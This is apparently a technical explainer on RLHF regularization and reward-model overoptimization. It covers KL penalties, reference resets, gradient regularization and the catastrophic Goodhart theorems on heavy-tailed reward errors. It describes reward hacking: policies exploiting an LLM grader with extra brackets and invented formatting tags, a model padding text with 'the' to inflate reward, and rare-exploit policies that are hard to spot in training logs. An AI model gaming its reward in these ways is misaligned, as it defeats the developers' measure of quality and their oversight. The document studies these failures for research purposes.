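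Çağatan and Akgün tried several entropy bonus sizes and two learning rates for each model, so their test of the bonus was reasonable. The KL penalty also needed careful tuning. Two penalized runs differed only in λ, but one performed well and the other overoptimized. The best λ also differed between models trained on the same data.

These results show that the reference matters, but they don't show that the penalty gives higher quality at a given KL divergence. The smaller model did nearly as well with no penalty and a low learning rate, as we would expect if the penalty only acted like early stopping. The researchers suggest how the penalty could do more than that. It lowers the reward of each response that is improbable under the reference, so training reinforces strange responses less from the start, whereas early stopping only limits how long training reinforces them.

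### When stopping early is not enough

If the penalty only stopped training sooner, a penalized policy could never beat the best checkpoint from an unpenalized run. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though their main aim was to replace the penalty. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions, and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later judged the policies, so its judgments served as the gold standard. The table shows how often each policy beat the reference responses.

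| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Training with the KL penalty outperformed training without it by 4 to 9 percentage points at every size, even though both used early stopping. This is evidence that the penalty can lead to better policies, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found. The training algorithms may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues' PPO limited the size of each update, while Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler method without that limit, so an explicit penalty could help more. However, Ackermann and colleagues did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

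Gradient regularization, an alternative to the KL penalty, is based on the idea that reward hacking happens at sharp peaks of the proxy reward. If a slight change to a response makes its score drop sharply, the high score was probably a mistake. Near such peaks, small changes to the model's parameters also tend to change the average reward a great deal. The method therefore subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the training objective, where the gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes with the parameters. This steers training toward flatter regions without tying the policy to a reference.

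The comparison was fair to the KL penalty. The researchers tried five values of λ for each of the two smaller models and two for the largest, while for the strength of gradient regularization they tried three for each smaller model and one for the largest. They also repeated the whole process twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new supervised and reward models. Gradient regularization beat the penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

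The theory behind the method assumes that similar responses have similar true quality, and its proof covers continuous actions rather than text. The method also doesn't protect against errors spread evenly over many responses. For example, a reward model that overrates every long answer could have a broad, flat region of wrongly high scores.

A second set of experiments used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Part of the reward was for correct formatting. The rest came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a small language model that was given the right answer and asked to grade the response. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

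| Source of reward, policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one's. With the language model as judge, unpenalized policies learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger policy. So the same λ of 0.05 could be harmful or very useful, depending on how easily the policy could exploit the reward. This comparison is less fair to the penalty than the AlpacaFarm one, because the researchers tuned neither λ nor the strength of gradient regularization for mathematics,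 but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization.

### Moving the reference

A reference reset replaces π0 with the current policy partway through training. The reset doesn't change the policy itself, whereas Wolf and colleagues' best design restarted the policy from the supervised model. After a reset, the KL divergence in the penalty drops to zero, and the policy can start moving away again.

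If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the calculation for repeated updates applies here too. Ackermann and colleagues point out that k stages lead to the same optimum as a single stage with coefficient λ/k. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each stage, but no longer limits how far it moves in total. With enough stages, the policy approaches the one it would reach with no penalty.

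The three-action example shows how large the difference can be. The table below uses λ = 0.5 and resets the reference after every stage. C is again the rare action with a reward of 1.0.

| Stage | Probability of C | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.27 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.22 | 3.30 |
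| 5 | 95% | 0.08 | 4.20 |

The divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.27 nats, but after five stages the policy is 4.2 nats from where it started and chooses C 95% of the time. A fixed reference with λ = 0.1 gives the same policy. If C's reward is a mistake, the resets remove most of the protection that λ = 0.5 would give with a fixed reference.

In experiments, resets often improved true quality, even though the argument above gives reason to expect them to make overoptimization worse. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They reset the reference every 200 training steps and used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

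| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers tuned λ for both methods on the Pythia models. With a fixed reference, they tried six values for the smaller model and four for the larger. They also plotted the smaller model's gold reward against its KL divergence from the initial policy, and no fixed λ matched the runs with resets. However, the runs with resets needed many more training steps.

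A weaker penalty does not explain the gain from resets. A fixed reference at λ = 0.06 and resets at λ = 0.3 have the same theoretical optimum after five stages. At that point, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Gradually lowering λ while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant λ, but not as well as resets.

Two policies can therefore have similar proxy rewards but differ in true quality because they took different paths during training. Within each stage, the proxy reward rose quickly and then leveled off. As training continued after that, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets work because each new stage starts from a flatter region, where the reward model is more reliable. This explanation fits their measurements but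 is less firmly established than the improvement from resets.

### Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

A reward model trained on the supervised model's responses becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more data of the same kind may not solve this. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, training it on unlimited comparisons of the supervised model's responses will give the best approximation for those responses, which may not be the best one for the policy's current output.

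Their method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those whose responses have become more probable under the current policy. For a comparison of responses y₁ and y₂, the weight is

w = ( π(y₁)/π0(y₁) ) · ( π(y₂)/π0(y₂) )

This needs no new human judgments. The new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy, so they also move the KL reference to that policy. They then train the policy again and can repeat the procedure.

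On Reddit summarization, with a gold reward model as judge, three rounds raised the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. Both figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. In a single run with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 47.3% to 75.4%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 or 4 points.

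The researchers also tested whether tuning λ would let PPO catch up with their method. Tuning raised PPO's gold reward, but at no value of λ they tried did it match their method's best gold reward or its gold reward at a given KL divergence. The comparison gave PPO an advantage, because they left their own method's λ at the default of 0.05. But it covered only one model and one random seed.

Another experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from moving the reference. Each row again shows a single run of the 1-billion-parameter model.

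| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a new KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained in two rounds, and the remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. The correction to the reward model was also very mild. Raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A comparison with a raw weight of e¹⁰⁰ then counts at most about 10% more than one with a raw weight of 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence for moving the reference than for correcting the reward model.

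### Combining the reference penalty with a step limit

Most RLHF programs keep the policy close to the original reference with a penalty and close to its own recent version with a separate limit on each update. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these constraints increasingly conflict as the policy moves away from the reference. They replace them with a single penalty,

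λ · [ s · KL(π‖π0) + (1 − s) · KL(π‖πₜ) ]

where πₜ is the current policy and s is the share of the penalty that applies to the original reference. They prove that this is equivalent to a penalty toward a blend of the two policies, proportional to π0ˢ · πₜ¹⁻ˢ. The blend moves along with the policy, so it acts like a gradual, partial reset.

Unlike full resets, the combined penalty still limits the total distance from π0 when s is above zero. If training converges, πₜ and the new policy are the same, and the closed-form solution becomes π0(a) · exp(u(a)/(sλ)) / Z. This is the optimum for an ordinary reference penalty with coefficient sλ. The rest of the penalty affects only how quickly the policy reaches this optimum.

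He et al. first added the combined penalty to PPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to be helpful. In comparisons judged by a larger Qwen2 model, ordinary PPO beat the supervised model 80.9% of the time, and PPO with the combined penalty beat it 88.4% of the time. A variant that also kept PPO's usual limit on updates reached 90.4%.

The comparison with the ordinary penalty was uneven. PPO used λ = 0.03, and the search over its values went no lower than 0.01. The combined penalties used λ = 0.02 with s = 0.3 and λ = 0.01 with s = 0.9, so their coefficients on the original reference were 0.006 and 0.009. Ordinary PPO was never tried with a reference penalty this weak, and that alone could explain part of the gain. The new versions also used a learning rate three times as high and made one pass over each batch instead of four.

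The researchers' main method, DAR, uses the combined penalty but replaces reinforcement learning with weighted imitation. The model imitates its own sampled responses, giving more weight to those with high rewards and those more probable under the original reference. GPT-4 Turbo judged DAR better than the supervised model in 92.4% of comparisons on average across summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness. The figure for GRPO, the best of the established methods, was 85.2%. The two methods were almost equal on harmlessness, so nearly all of DAR's lead came from summarization and helpfulness. The comparison was fairer to GRPO than to PPO, because the search over GRPO's λ went down to 0.001.

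DAR's higher win rates do not come from the combined penalty alone. When He and colleagues used the same penalty with ordinary reinforcement learning instead of weighted imitation, training became unstable and the reward collapsed. They also report that DAR earns more reward for a given KL divergence, but they measured reward with the same language model that supplied the training signal. They also measured DAR's divergence from the blended reference, but the other methods' divergence from the original one. We can therefore learn little from the plots about true quality at equal distances from the supervised model.

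Their experiments offer some support for keeping the original reference. Lowering s improved performance and made responses longer, but at s = 0, with no penalty for diverging from the supervised model, responses became unnecessarily long and 8% of them never ended properly.

### Current practice

Despite these alternatives, a KL penalty toward a fixed reference remains the most common constraint in RLHF. The reference can be the supervised model or an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In the *Regularization* chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert notes that many other regularization techniques last for only one model generation. Developers often add them to stabilize a particular experiment and later find a simpler setup that works without them.

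Few developers still use Ziegler and colleagues' method of adjusting λ to hold a target divergence. According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's 2026 course, the usual choice is a small, constant λ, such as the 0.05 in the open-source training program Open Instruct. Developers also watch the KL divergence during training, since a very large value usually indicates a programming error or a broken model. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, developers often drop the KL penalty because rewards based on these checks are much harder to exploit than a reward model.

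Keeping the divergence small may also help a model retain earlier skills, a benefit unrelated to errors in the reward. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that the more a model diverged from its initial version on a new task, the more it forgot of earlier ones. The KL divergence measured on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, though they used KL(π0‖π), the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, because it learns from the model's own responses. But a small KL divergence is not always enough to preserve other skills. The InstructGPT team combined the penalty with some of the original next-token training to reverse a drop in performance on standard language tests.

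## Why can heavy-tailed reward errors defeat the KL penalty?

When rewards are unbounded, a reward model that very occasionally makes an enormous mistake can give a policy a large gain in proxy reward for a small KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more true utility than the reference.

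The term "catastrophic Goodhart" comes from an earlier forum post in the same project, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). It means that all the benefit of optimization is lost, not that the outcome is worse than before. When a reader objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe, the reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network trained on a new task completely loses an old one.

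### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. A reward U is heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, however small,

exp(s · t) · P(U > t) → ∞ as t grows

The probability of exceeding t then falls more slowly than any exponential. Equivalently, log(1/P(U > t))/t goes to zero as t grows. Here log(1/P(U > t)) is the KL divergence from the reference of a policy for which U always exceeds t and which otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities. The table gives this divergence in nats for four distributions.

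| P(U > t) under the reference | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 53 | 5,006 | 500,008 | Light |
| exp(−t) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Light |
| exp(−√t) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | Heavy |
| t⁻³ | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | Heavy |

Going from a reward of 100 to 1,000 takes another 900 nats with the exponential tail, but only another 6.9 with the power law t⁻³. Personal wealth and financial returns are standard examples of heavy-tailed quantities.

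### A high average reward at almost no divergence

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

The proof constructs such a distribution from a constant c and a high threshold t. Let q = P(U > t) be the probability of a reward above t under the reference. The new distribution raises this probability from q to c/t, but keeps the relative probabilities among outcomes above t and among those below.

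The mean rises by the probability moved times the gap between the two groups:

(c/t − q) · (mean above t − mean up to t)

The mean above t is more than t, and the mean up to t is at most μ, so the rise is at least (c/t − q) · (t − μ). Because μ is finite, t · q goes to zero as t grows, and this lower bound approaches c. The outcomes above t have a total probability of only c/t, but each is worth more than t, so together they contribute more than c to the new average.

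The divergence has only two terms, because every outcome in a group changes by the same factor:

KL = (c/t) · log( (c/t)/q ) + (1 − c/t) · log( (1 − c/t)/(1 − q) )

For large t, the second term is negative and the first is less than c · log(1/q)/t. For a heavy tail, log(1/q)/t goes to zero as t grows, so the KL divergence goes to zero too. Since c can be any number, the mean can be as high as one likes.

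The next table works this out for c = 5.

| Reference tail | t | Average reward, before and after | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ | 1,000 | 1.5 → 9.0 | 0.07 |
| t⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 1.5 → 9.0 | 0.00014 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000 | 1.0 → 6.0 | 4.97 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000,000 | 1.0 → 6.0 | 5.00 |
| Bell curve | 1,000 | 0 → 5.0 | 2,500 |
| Bell curve | 1,000,000 | 0 → 5.0 | 2,500,000 |

The gain under the power law is 7.5 instead of 5 because outcomes above t average 1.5t. Raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain only when the tail is heavy.

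If c grows slowly with t, the average reward rises while the divergence falls. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which outcomes above t have a probability of 1/t^0.8. For the power law above, raising t from 1,000 to 10¹² then increases the gain in average reward from 6 to 377 and reduces the divergence from 0.06 nats to about 0.00000002 nats.

Such a policy is hard to recognize from its output. With c = 5 and t = 1,000,000, it gives an extreme response once in 200,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference. Someone who read 10,000 of its responses would have a 5% chance of seeing an extreme one.

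### No penalty coefficient is large enough

The penalized objective is the average reward minus λ · KL. If the average reward can exceed any M while the KL divergence stays below any ε, the objective can exceed M − λ · ε, so it has no maximum for any λ. Even at λ = 1,000,000, the policy with c = 5 and t = 10¹² gains 7.5 in average reward with a penalty of only 0.0003.

The closed-form solution fails for the same reason. It divides by Z, the reference's average of exp(U/λ), and for every threshold t

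Z ≥ exp(t/λ) · P(U > t)

For a heavy tail, the right-hand side grows without limit whatever the value of λ, so Z is infinite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes catastrophic Goodhart to the closed-form policy, which can put disproportionate weight on extreme rewards. With a truly heavy tail, that policy does not exist, and there is instead an endless series of better and better policies.

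### Light tails limit the gain

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where rewards under the reference policy are light-tailed. A limit on KL divergence then also limits the average reward, and as the divergence goes to zero, so does the gain in average reward over the reference policy.

Kwa and colleagues prove this by finding the distribution with the least divergence for a given mean, which has the same exponential form as the penalized optimum. The bound behind Gao's square-root law gives a shorter route. For any λ at which Z is finite,

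gain in average reward ≤ λ · log( average of exp((U − μ)/λ) ) + λ · KL

A light tail makes the average finite once λ is large enough, and the first term then shrinks to zero as λ grows. When KL is tiny, λ can be large enough to make the first term small while λ · KL also stays small.

For an exponential tail with mean 1, the highest possible mean m at a given divergence satisfies m − 1 − log m = KL. The highest mean is therefore 1.15 at 0.01 nats, 1.52 at 0.1 nats and 3.15 at 1 nat. Reaching a mean of 6 takes at least 3.2 nats by any method, so only part of the 5 nats in the table could be due to an inefficient construction.

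The definition of a heavy tail concerns only high values, so this argument limits only gains. Losses also approach zero as the divergence does if the lower tail is light. If the lower tail is heavy, a policy can cause enormous losses with almost no divergence by very rarely giving very bad responses.

### From rewards to tokens

Theorem 1 assumes that the distribution of rewards can be changed directly, but a language model can only change the probabilities of its next tokens. Theorem 3 shows that the result still holds under this restriction. The proof multiplies the reference model's probability of each complete response by one of two factors, depending on whether the response's reward exceeds t. Responses with equal rewards have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the new and reference distributions is the same over responses as over rewards.

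A policy can produce this new distribution of responses one token at a time. At each position, it gives each token the probability that the token comes next under the new distribution, given the text so far. Each response then gets its new probability. The per-token divergences add up to the divergence of the whole response, which is small, so they are small too.

In the power-law example with t = 1,000, the policy makes each extreme response five million times as likely. For a 100-token response, each token needs to become only 1.17 times as likely on average.

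The theorem assumes that adding a token has a deterministic result and that the reward depends only on the finished text, both of which are true in RLHF. An agent in a random environment has less control over what happens, so heavy tails that come from luck in the environment aren't necessarily exploitable in this way. For example, a lottery player's winnings are heavy-tailed, but choosing different tickets doesn't raise the chance of winning.

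### What happens to true utility

The catastrophic Goodhart result combines Theorems 2 and 3. As before, let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. Suppose V is light-tailed but the errors make U heavy-tailed. By Theorem 3, some policies have a proxy reward that grows without limit as their KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero. By Theorem 2, the true utility of those policies cannot end up above the reference policy's, so the extra proxy reward comes entirely from error.

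This argument requires true utility, V, to be light-tailed, but it doesn't assume that the errors are independent of V. If V is heavy-tailed too, a small KL divergence barely constrains its average. Someone asked about this case in a discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), the post that first set out the result, and was told that the outcome "could be anything", including infinite true utility.

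### The claim about light-tailed errors

In Theorem 4, Kwa and colleagues claim that the true utility of the penalized optimum grows without limit as λ goes to zero if X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. Elsewhere in the paper they add that X and V must be independent, but the formal statement omits this condition, and the claim is false without it. For example, if V is normally distributed and X = −2V, then the proxy reward U equals −V, so raising it lowers the true utility V without limit.

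The published proof has a gap as well. It splits the optimal policy's responses at the median proxy reward and shows that the average true utility is at least half the average of the lower group plus half the overall average. It then assumes that the overall average is infinite in the limit, which is the result to be proved.

A short argument repairs the theorem under stronger conditions. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(U/λ), which equals exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ). If V and X are independent under the reference, they remain independent after this reweighting, so the factor for X does not affect the distribution of V. True utility is therefore distributed as it would be with a perfect reward model. As λ falls, probability shifts toward higher values of V, and the average of V grows without limit.

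For example, suppose true utility V and error X follow independent bell curves with standard deviations 1 and 2. At λ = 0.1, average true utility is 10 with or without the errors. The errors only move the policy further from the reference, to 250 nats instead of 50.

This argument works only if the averages of exp(V/λ) and exp(X/λ) are finite at every λ, so both tails must be lighter than every exponential. Normal distributions and bounded variables meet this condition, but the exponential distribution does not, although it counts as light-tailed. Suppose V is exponential with mean 1 and X is exponential with mean 2.

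| λ | Average true utility V | Average error X |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 6.0 |
| 2.1 | 1.91 | 42.0 |

As λ falls toward 2, true utility approaches 2 while the error grows without limit. When λ is 2 or less, Z is infinite and there is no optimum. Independent, light-tailed errors therefore don't guarantee that true utility keeps growing. The exponential distribution is the borderline case, in which optimization can raise true utility by only a limited amount while the error keeps growing.

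### Selecting responses with high rewards

The last two theorems replace the KL penalty with a simpler kind of optimization, which draws responses from the reference and keeps only those whose proxy reward is at least t. The 2023 posts used this model, and best-of-n sampling closely resembles it. These theorems require the errors to be independent of true utility.

A response with true utility 0 needs an error of at least t to pass the threshold, while one with true utility 2 needs an error of at least t − 2. The table shows how much more likely the better response is to pass.

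| Distribution of errors | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 82 million times | about 10⁸⁶ times |
| P(X > t) = exp(−t) | 7.4 times | 7.4 times |
| P(X > t) = t⁻³ | 1.95 times | 1.06 times |

Raising the reward threshold increasingly favors the better response if errors follow a bell curve, but if they follow a power law, its advantage eventually almost disappears. For example, at a threshold of 100, a response with a true quality of 2 needs an error above 98, while one with a true quality of 0 needs an error above 100. Under a power law, those errors are almost equally rare.

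Theorem 5 gives conditions for the bad case, in which the average true utility of the selected responses returns to the reference's average as t grows. V must have a finite mean, and its tail must be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. X must be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, almost always just one of them is very large.

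The proof divides the responses that pass the threshold by their true utility:

- Very low V requires an even larger error than usual, so these responses are too rare to matter.
- Ordinary V makes almost no difference to the chance of passing, so these responses keep their original distribution.
- A response with both V and X moderately large is improbable, because heavy tails favor one extreme value over two moderate ones.
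- Responses that pass mainly because V is close to t or above it would raise the average, since each contributes at least about t. The condition on the tails ensures that they become rare fast enough to cancel this.

Under Theorem 6, selection raises average true utility without limit if V has a finite mean but no upper limit and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, which again means that X has a tail lighter than every exponential. V's upper tail can be light or heavy. Exponential errors are a borderline case that neither theorem covers. If V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and X is exponential with mean 1, strict selection raises average true utility by 1 and no further.

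Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n sampling, drawing true utility V and error X independently and increasing n from 1 to 65,536. The standard deviation of V was twice that of X, except with one error distribution that has infinite variance. With bell-curve errors, the true utility of the chosen sample rose throughout. They also paired each of three moderately heavy-tailed error distributions with each of two distributions of true utility. In all six combinations true utility rose at first, and in five it began to fall at an n of about 100 or 1,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.6 to 5.9 nats by the best-of-n formula. In the sixth, it peaked much later. With the infinite-variance errors, increasing n never clearly raised true utility.

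So heavy-tailed errors can do harm well before the limit that the theorems describe, and can make quality rise and then fall, as in Gao's results, even when the errors are independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether hard optimization becomes useless or harmful.

### When errors depend on quality

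Independence is a strong assumption. A reader reviewing *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that people worry about Goodhart's law precisely because a proxy behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. A judge who evaluates ordinary proposals well may be helpless against a skillfully manipulative one, and independent noise does not describe that kind of failure.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023) proves that when errors are independent of true utility, selecting for high proxy reward never makes average true utility worse than choosing at random. It also shows that without independence, selection can be worse than random even if the errors average zero at every level of true utility. This can happen when the errors are largest for the worst responses, so that the highest scores go to terrible responses with large positive errors.

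Even light-tailed errors offer little protection when their size depends on true utility, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Responses with V between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. As the proxy reward threshold rises, the responses that pass it come almost entirely from the middle group, where V is at most 1, so mean true utility cannot keep rising. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but the limit is 1, because better responses within that group are still more likely to pass. If every response had errors with standard deviation 2, mean true utility would keep rising, at about a fifth of the threshold. Making the reward model perfect for the best responses therefore makes optimization much less useful in this example.

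Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two dependent cases. If V and X jointly follow bell curves with mean zero, the average true utility of responses with proxy reward above t is roughly

t · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U)

This keeps rising whenever true utility varies more than the error does. In the earlier counterexample, X = −2V, so the error varies more than true utility. The covariance is −2, and the formula gives −t.

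In the other case, true utility is exponential with mean 1, and errors tend to be larger when it is lower. If the errors have a power-law tail of t⁻³, responses with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true utility of about one millionth. As the proxy reward rises, true utility falls to its minimum instead of returning to its average. It falls faster when the power-law tail is lighter, because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a bad response. The relationship between errors and quality can therefore matter as much as how heavy the errors' tails are.

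### Every real reward is bounded

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, so it can write only finitely many responses, and one of them has the highest reward. Strictly speaking, then, no reward model is heavy-tailed, Z is always finite, and the penalized optimum exists. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range.

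The problem is still serious when rewards are bounded. If we use the power law t⁻³ again but set every score above a ceiling B to B, responses at the ceiling have a reference probability of B⁻³. They start to dominate the optimal policy when λ falls below about B/log(B³).

| Ceiling B | λ below which responses at the ceiling dominate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 24,000 |

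For an exponential tail, the corresponding value is about 1 regardless of the ceiling. With a heavy tail, a penalty strong enough for one ceiling is far too weak for a higher one. At the small values of λ common in RLHF, the optimal policy for B = 1,000 gives responses at the ceiling almost every time, at a divergence of about 21 nats. The policies in Theorem 3 instead exploit the errors rarely and stay close to the reference. The penalty fails in both cases, but a policy that almost always gives the extreme response would be easy to notice.

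### Would training find these policies?

The theorems prove that certain policies exist, not that reinforcement learning reaches them. Kwa and colleagues point out that low-divergence policies are only one family of policies that score high on the objective. They think training is more likely to increase reward and divergence together, in which case true utility may rise too.

Some designs do favor the low-divergence family. If the objective uses a bounded function of the average reward, such as one that levels off at 1, a policy near that limit can improve only by reducing its divergence, so its true utility returns to the reference's. A controller that holds KL at a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, also limits how much true utility a policy can gain. Kwa and colleagues expect that gain to be close to zero, because once a policy gets most of its average reward from rare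 errors, making those errors more extreme raises the average far more than improving its ordinary responses does. This argument relies on a simplified model and is not a proof.

Training also can't reinforce an extreme response until it has sampled one. In the power-law example, a run that samples a million responses has about a 0.1% chance of producing a reward above 1,000, but it would typically produce one above 100. Raising the probability of rewards above 100 to 5% would lift the average reward from 1.5 to 8.9 with a KL divergence of 0.49 nats, which is still a large gain for very little divergence.

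A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued that the problem is easy to catch, because a reward large enough to change the policy would stand out in the training logs. The authors agreed and now say that such a policy could be "difficult" to detect, rather than "impossible". They remain concerned about future training methods that generalize to extreme responses without ever sampling them, or whose internal workings people cannot inspect. For current methods, the reader seems right as long as somebody checks for outliers.

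Two experiments trained language models on rewards with artificially heavy tails. In one, Kwa and colleagues treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model using PPO and a penalty that was adjusted automatically toward a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. This behavior was easy to learn because each extra "the" raised the reward a little more. The researchers note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

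Zhang and colleagues made a learned reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same ones, but it greatly increases the influence of extreme scores on reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a KL penalty at λ = 1 and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. With the transformed rewards, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the KL divergence grew, while the proxy reward generally kept climbing. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead gave the same pattern.

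In both experiments the penalty failed to stop the policy from exploiting the reward, but neither produced the kind of policy described in Theorem 3, which looks normal almost all the time. The repeated "the" was obvious, and in Zhang and colleagues' runs the policy collapsed as it moved away from the reference, not as its divergence approached zero.

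## Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Judging by the few published measurements, the errors of real reward models are probably not heavy-tailed on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous case. But they measured the tails of the reward, not of its error, and sampling can miss very high scores if they are rare enough.

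### Reading a tail from a sample

A finite sample always has a largest value, so no sample can prove that a tail is heavy or light. Statisticians instead compare the largest values in the sample with those they would expect from a known distribution.

A probability plot shows each value in the sorted sample against the value expected at that rank under a comparison distribution, such as a bell curve or an exponential. If the sample follows that distribution, the points lie on a straight line. If they bend upward at the right-hand end, the sample has a heavier tail than the comparison distribution. The exponential plot matters more here because a heavy tail is one that falls more slowly than any exponential, so a tail can be heavier than a bell curve's and still be light.

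The Hill estimator helps detect power laws. It takes the k highest scores, divides each by the next highest score after them, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the two highest scores are 12 and 10 and the next is 8, the estimate for k = 2 is 0.31. For a power law t⁻ᵃ, the estimate is about 1/a for any small k, so a plot of the estimate against k levels off. For a light tail, the estimate keeps shrinking as k falls.

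The estimator is not ideal for reward models. Some heavy tails, such as exp(−√t), are not power laws, so the estimate doesn't level off for them either. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, even though the reward model still predicts the same preferences. In the example, adding 10 to all three scores cuts the estimate to 0.15.

### Measurements of two reward models

The smaller reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, has 1.4 billion parameters and is based on Pythia. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, has 7 billion. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Kwa and colleagues had each model score 30,000 strings of 1,024 tokens picked uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat wrote by continuing from five random tokens.

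| Reward model and text | Normal plot | Exponential plot | Hill estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, random tokens | Close to a bell curve | – | – |
| Starling, random tokens | Heavier than a bell curve | Fits a light or a heavy tail, with one outlier | About 0.20 for the highest scores, unsteady below |
| Starling, Llama's texts | Close to a bell curve | Bends downward, so light | Never levels off |

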